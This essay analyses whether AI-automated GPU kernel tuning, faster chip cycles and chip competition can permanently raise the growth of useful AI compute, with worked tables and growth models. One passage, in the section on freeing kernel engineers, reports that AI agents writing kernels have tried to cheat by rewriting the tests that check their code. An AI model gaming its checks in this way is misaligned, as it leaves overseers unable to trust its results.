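Experiments may gain less from better kernels than the table implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Many experiments try new designs, which often lack tuned kernels. GatedDeltaNet's existing code, for example, left room for a speed-up of up to 4.1×. A faster version of standard attention doesn't help an experiment that replaces attention. AI agents that write decent kernels for each new design within hours might help more, although nobody seems to have measured how efficiently experimental code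 uses its chips.

Faster experiments also speed up research less than proportionally. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would progress 40% more slowly. This implies that progress is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.22, so 25% more useful compute for experiments would speed up a researcher by about 5%. If those guesses are right, compute is a milder bottleneck than skeptics fear, so getting around it would speed up research less.

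The larger problem with the reply is that raising utilization can relieve the bottleneck only once. In the fixed-proportion case, where only compute counts, raising utilization from 0.40 to 1 would multiply research effort by 2.5. After that, a company would have to buy chips or find ways to test ideas with less compute. Eth and Davidson think finding such ways is plausible, because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. Forethought is more cautious about the most important experiments. These use about as much compute as training a leading model, so they have grown along with the models.

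Training time sets a further limit. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop, from one AI system to its successor, shrinks toward zero. Higher utilization shortens the cycle, but a training run that takes three months at a utilization of 0.40 would still take about five weeks at 1.00 with the same chips, algorithm and number format.

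## Whether a gain repeated on every chip adds up to faster growth

A single rise in utilization can't keep raising growth, but makers replace their chips every year or two, and the tuning starts again each time. If AI speeds up the tuning on every new chip, its gains might seem never to run out. The argument has four steps:

1. Each new chip lowers utilization, because its software is untuned.
2. AI recovers the loss sooner than engineers would, on every new chip.
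3. A gain from AI therefore arrives with every generation.
4. So useful compute grows faster for as long as new chips keep coming.

The second step is still partly a guess about future agents, but even if it is true, the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. The gain in step 3 is the difference between an AI-tuned fleet and a human-tuned one at the same date. Growth is the change in a fleet over time, and from the second generation on, the earlier fleet already had the gain.

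### Three generations with and without AI

Suppose each chip generation has three times the peak throughput of the one before. The fleet formula gives a mean utilization of 0.419 if engineers tune the chips with a one-year lag and 0.496 if AI cuts the lag to three months.

| Generation | Peak | Useful compute without AI | Useful compute with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.419 | 0.496 | 0.077 | 1.18 |
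| 2 | 3 | 1.257 | 1.488 | 0.231 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.771 | 4.464 | 0.693 | 1.18 |

Useful compute triples with each generation in both columns. The difference between them also triples, so the benefit gets larger but stays the same proportion of useful compute.

AI has to repeat its work on every chip just to keep the ratio at 1.18. If it skipped the third generation, useful compute would fall back to 3.771, and growth in that generation would be only 2.5×.

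For the gains to compound, the ratio would have to rise from 1.18 to 1.40 and then to 1.66. Mean utilization would need to reach 0.587 in the second generation, above the mature value of 0.55, and exceed 1 by the sixth.

It is easy to multiply these gains together by mistake when reading real announcements, because companies publicize the gains from tuning and have little reason to publicize the drop in utilization when a new chip launches. Tuning a chip from 0.30 to 0.55 utilization speeds it up by 1.83×, and three such gains multiply to 6.2×. But utilization after the third chip is still 0.55, because each launch took it back to 0.30.

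### Lags that shrink with each generation

The ratio does rise if AI gets better at tuning from one chip to the next. If the lag halves with each generation, from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, mean utilization rises from 0.419 to 0.461, 0.496 and 0.520. Useful compute then grows by about 3.30×, 3.23× and 3.14× per generation instead of 3×. The extra growth fades because utilization cannot pass 0.55. Over any number of generations, the utilization gains multiply to at most 1.31×, the gain from removing the lag altogether.

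Some evidence suggests that software work is getting faster. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, report that AMD struggled for many months to match Nvidia at running the model DeepSeek R1 across several machines, but was making good progress on a newer model, MiniMax M3, from the day of its release. They credit better libraries and greater urgency at AMD. In their own benchmarking work, they credit AI agents with fixes that a team of 2.5 engineers could not have made so quickly three to six months earlier. But this evidence is about new models on existing chips, and a new chip also needs a working compiler and new kernels.

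### OpenAI's forecast of July 2026

OpenAI, which has direct experience of such work, expects it to speed up. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, rewrote the kernels used to serve customers. Together with the model's other kernel improvements, this cut the total cost of serving by 20%, so the same money buys 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much output. If the gain applied to all of a company's compute, it would equal 2.4 months of growth at a rate of tripling every year.

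GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own draft model, a small model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check in one pass. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's design, and that the result made token generation over 15% more efficient. A draft model has to predict what one particular main model would write, so this gain, too, probably has to be achieved again when the main model changes.

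OpenAI measured both percentages itself and published them without the starting cost, the type of chip or the period they cover. A day later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) made the more modest claim that the kernel work, done within a process led by people, "helped reduce" the cost by 20%.

OpenAI's claim of acceleration is a forecast. In the first post, it is optimistic that the pace of optimization will accelerate. In the second, it describes a loop in which better models accelerate its ability to improve efficiency. A single saving can't test either statement, because it compares costs at two dates and so gives only one rate of improvement. Showing whether that rate is rising takes costs from at least three dates.

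Other reports don't fill the gap. Four weeks earlier, *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half* (Hess, 2026) reported a larger claimed saving. If the two savings are separate, together they cut costs by a factor of 2.5. If the 20% is part of the earlier halving, the total is a factor of 2. A halving followed by a 20% cut would even suggest a slowdown, though nobody outside the company knows how long each took.

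Prices are also a poor guide. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80% and its middle model by 20%, and left the price of Sol unchanged. Kernel savings of 20% can't explain an 80% price cut, so other efficiencies or a lower profit margin must account for most of it.

OpenAI could support its forecast by publishing the cost per million tokens every six months for one model on one type of chip, with the number format, workload and response speed held constant. Three successive cuts of 20% would indicate a steady pace. Cuts of 20%, 30% and 40% would indicate acceleration, but better kernels alone could not sustain it for long. If the kernels start at 40% of the hardware limit, the third cut would require them to reach 119% of it. Steady cuts of 20% would also have to stop after the fourth, when the kernels would be at 98% of the limit.

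It would help to have an estimate of what OpenAI's engineers would have saved without the model, since they had already been cutting costs for years. It would also help to have the same cost series for each new chip, starting from its launch. If tuning took six months on one chip, three on the next and one on the third, that would be evidence that the lag is shrinking, but not that growth is permanently faster.

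### Rival chips and lower prices

The analysis so far has assumed that software doesn't affect the supply of chips, but better tuning might change that supply. Nvidia has long benefited from customers' reluctance to rewrite their kernels for another maker's chips. If AI makes the rewriting cheap, customers can buy from whichever maker offers the most useful work per dollar.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had got AMD's MI355X chip running in about three days with almost no human help. Anthropic estimates that this used to take dozens of engineers six to 12 months. The three days cover only prompt processing, the step before a model starts its reply, for one Anthropic model. Anthropic promised a "useful level of performance" but published no comparison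 with Nvidia's speed. It expects AMD's next generation in the first half of 2027, which will be a chance to repeat the work on an unfamiliar design.

AMD's chips can already compete on some work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark for long sessions with AI agents. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's newer GB300 on performance per dollar at response times between 40 and 60 seconds. The MI355X was running AMD's own serving software, and AMD hadn't yet moved its improvements to vLLM, the open-source system that many customers use instead.

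Customers also benefit from having another supplier they could switch to. OpenAI's finance chief writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that a choice of suppliers helps the company maintain "pricing discipline". OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, adds to that choice.

A single price cut is a level effect, however. Faster growth would require competition to make prices fall more quickly year after year.

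The supply of parts may prevent even the one-time gain. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's new MI455X are the only chips shipping in 2026 with HBM4, the latest generation of fast memory. They also think AMD dropped a planned second tier of up to a terabyte of cheaper memory per chip because memory supply was tight. If two chipmakers compete for the same scarce parts, a price war between them may move profit to their customers without adding many chips.

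AI agents don't completely remove Nvidia's software advantage either. Each agent needs GPUs to test its code, and one engineer can run dozens of agents. AMD's stable clusters for internal development are less than a tenth the size of Nvidia's, according to the same analysis, and its managers have sometimes moved machines from software teams to other uses. Meanwhile, the hardest work has moved from single kernels to spreading a model over many machines, where AMD's optimizations often work separately but fail when combined.

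### Engineers with time for other research

If agents take over kernel work, the people who did it can work on training methods, where the gains have no obvious upper limit. At an AMD event in July 2026, OpenAI's Philippe Tillet, who works on GPU programming, said that agents were "taking over our jobs, in a sense, as kernel engineers".

Suppose a company has 500 researchers and can move 50 kernel engineers to join them. Research effort rises by 10%. With λ at 0.5, progress is at first 5% faster. With r at 0.7 and research effort otherwise growing at its old pace, algorithmic efficiency ends up about 7% higher than it would have been, and its growth returns to the old rate. The engineers are free for good, because the next chip won't call them back, but a company can free them only once. (The exception is again the special case of r = 1, with a fixed stock of chips and AI doing all the research.)

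The number of people this frees is uncertain. OpenAI counts 3.1 workdays of agent work for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures the work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Kernel agents also create work. Shan and colleagues found that much of the engineering in AMD's agent tools goes into preventing cheating, such as an agent rewriting the test that checks its kernel.

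### When learning limits invention

A change in how often new chips appear could have a larger effect. If quick tuning leads companies to replace their chips sooner, or designers to make bolder changes, installed peak compute grows faster. This is a growth effect if the faster rate lasts.

*Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (Young, 1993) offers a model of how this could happen, combining two older kinds of theory. In one, growth comes from costly research, and inventions work at full potential immediately. In the other, growth comes from production experience, which yields improvements without limit. Young found both assumptions hard to reconcile with history, because experience with any one technique eventually stops bringing gains, and most inventions start out worse than what they are meant to replace. Steamships dominated short routes by 1850, but on long voyages they did not fully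 displace sailing ships until the mid-1880s, after many improvements to their engines.

In Young's model, goods form a line from the simplest to the most advanced. People have invented every good up to a point N and have fully learned to make every good up to an earlier point T. Beyond T, the more advanced a good is, the more labor it takes to make, because people have less relevant experience. The two points move according to

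speed of invention = research labor ÷ a

speed of learning = ψ · (labor making goods that people are still learning to make)

Here a is the labor needed to invent a new good, and ψ is how fast each worker learns. Experience with one good helps with the others. In the long run, invention and learning must proceed at the same speed, which sets the growth rate.

What limits growth depends on how profitable invention is:

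- If invention costs too much for the size of the market, nobody invents. People run out of things to learn and growth stops, however fast they learn.
- If invention is very profitable, new goods pile up ahead of people's ability to make them. Learning then sets the pace, and a subsidy for invention only lengthens the queue.
- Between these extremes, both faster learning and cheaper invention raise growth.

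When learning sets the pace, half of the production workers make goods that people are still learning to make. With a workforce of L, production employs whoever isn't in research, so the growth rate g satisfies g = ψ · (L − g · a) ÷ 2, which rearranges to

g = ψL ÷ (2 + ψa)

If ψa is 0.5, doubling the speed of learning raises growth by a factor of 1.67. Growth less than doubles because faster learning also draws more workers into research to keep developing new goods.

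Chipmakers do invent, so the zero-growth case doesn't apply to them. In the other two cases, faster learning raises growth permanently. Young's model therefore supports the recurrence argument in a way the fleet formula doesn't, because the formula takes the arrival of new hardware as given, while in Young's model it depends on how quickly people learn to use what they have.

### Whether buyers wait for software

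For chips, this mechanism works only if untuned software delays purchases or discourages new designs. A rough calculation suggests that it could. Suppose a tuned old chip runs at 0.55 utilization, and a new chip with three times the peak performance starts at 0.30. If the new chip costs 1.6 times as much to own and run, as the GB200 did compared with the H100, the two do almost the same work per dollar on the first day (0.56 against 0.55). Three months later, the new chip does 21% more work per dollar than the old one with a one-year lag, and 56% more with a three-month lag. The shorter lag gives a cautious buyer a much better reason to switch early.

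Jovanovic and Nyarko model a similar choice in *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*. A producer who switches to a better technology loses some of the expertise gained on the old one, and the loss may be large enough to prevent the switch. Tuning that took little effort would reduce that loss.

It would also give designers more freedom to depart from earlier chips. If a radical design started at 0.20 instead of 0.30, it would do 32% less work per dollar than the old chip on the first day, and few customers would accept that for a year. Nvidia kept Rubin's instructions very similar to Blackwell's, while AMD gave the MI455X a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD's engineers have to maintain and test two sets of kernels.

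But cheap tuning can also keep old chips in service. Nvidia's Hopper chips perform poorly on Kimi K3, partly because the model is huge and partly because nobody has written tuned kernels for it on Hopper. SemiAnalysis attributes part of the performance gap between chip generations to the greater engineering attention newer chips get. If agents gave old chips the same attention, owners would have less reason to replace them.

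A shorter cycle could have a large effect. If each generation triples installed peak and the interval between generations falls from 12 months to 11, growth rises from 3× to 3.3× a year. After five years, installed peak is 1.65 times what it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. But this assumes that designers can still triple the peak in 11 months. If memory and manufacturing improve no faster than before, an 11-month generation brings only 2.7×, and yearly growth stays at 3×.

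### What sets the pace of new chips

In 2026, hardware seems to have delayed new chips more than software did. To compete with the MI455X, Nvidia raised the memory speed it wanted for Rubin well above the industry standard. Shan and colleagues report that memory suppliers had to rework their HBM4 to reach that speed, which delayed Rubin's output. They describe the problem as solved by July. Faster kernels would not have shortened the delay.

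AMD had difficulty assembling its Helios rack, which connects 72 MI455X chips. Each rack needs more than 550 extra chips to restore weakened signals. It also has 1,728 cables inside the trays that hold the network switches, and any of these cables can fail during assembly. Similar cables had caused problems in Nvidia's previous racks, and Nvidia removed them for Rubin, but too late for AMD to copy the change. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* gives AMD's more favorable account, in which Helios is in full production and new chips follow an annual road map.

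The MI455X's software was unfinished too. In July, the open-source serving systems could not yet spread the parts of a mixture-of-experts model across a whole Helios rack, and AMD had postponed its public nightly tests to October. That could limit the useful work the first racks do. But finishing the software earlier would not have produced more racks, so it would mainly have shortened the maturation lag. Tillet said that one OpenAI engineer needed only a few days to confirm that everything worked on the company's first Helios racks, which suggests that software caused little delay for at least this customer.

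A shortage of electricity limits how many chips a company can run, but it may also encourage the company to replace them sooner, since newer chips usually do more work per watt.

Designing chips also takes time, and AI can work on the hardware design directly. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI reports that its models rewrote circuits in AMD's next flagship GPU and improved them by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI describes this as about a year of progress in under five months. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* cautions that the figure applies to individual blocks of the chip and doesn't mean the GPU will have 14% more computing power.

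Better circuits also take a long time to reach customers. OpenAI began using AI on the design of Jalapeño in early 2025. Engineering samples were running by June 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* puts the first small deployments in late 2026 and a broad rollout in 2027. Even if AI halved the design time, manufacturing and testing would take as long as before.

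Unlike kernel tuning, circuit improvements can carry over to a new chip. AMD has put some of OpenAI's changes into its design files for future versions. If AI added 14% to peak throughput in every generation, on top of what engineers would have found, each generation would multiply peak throughput by 3.4 instead of 3, and the gains would compound. That would need new ideas each time and improvements across the whole chip, but the published result covers one round on selected blocks.
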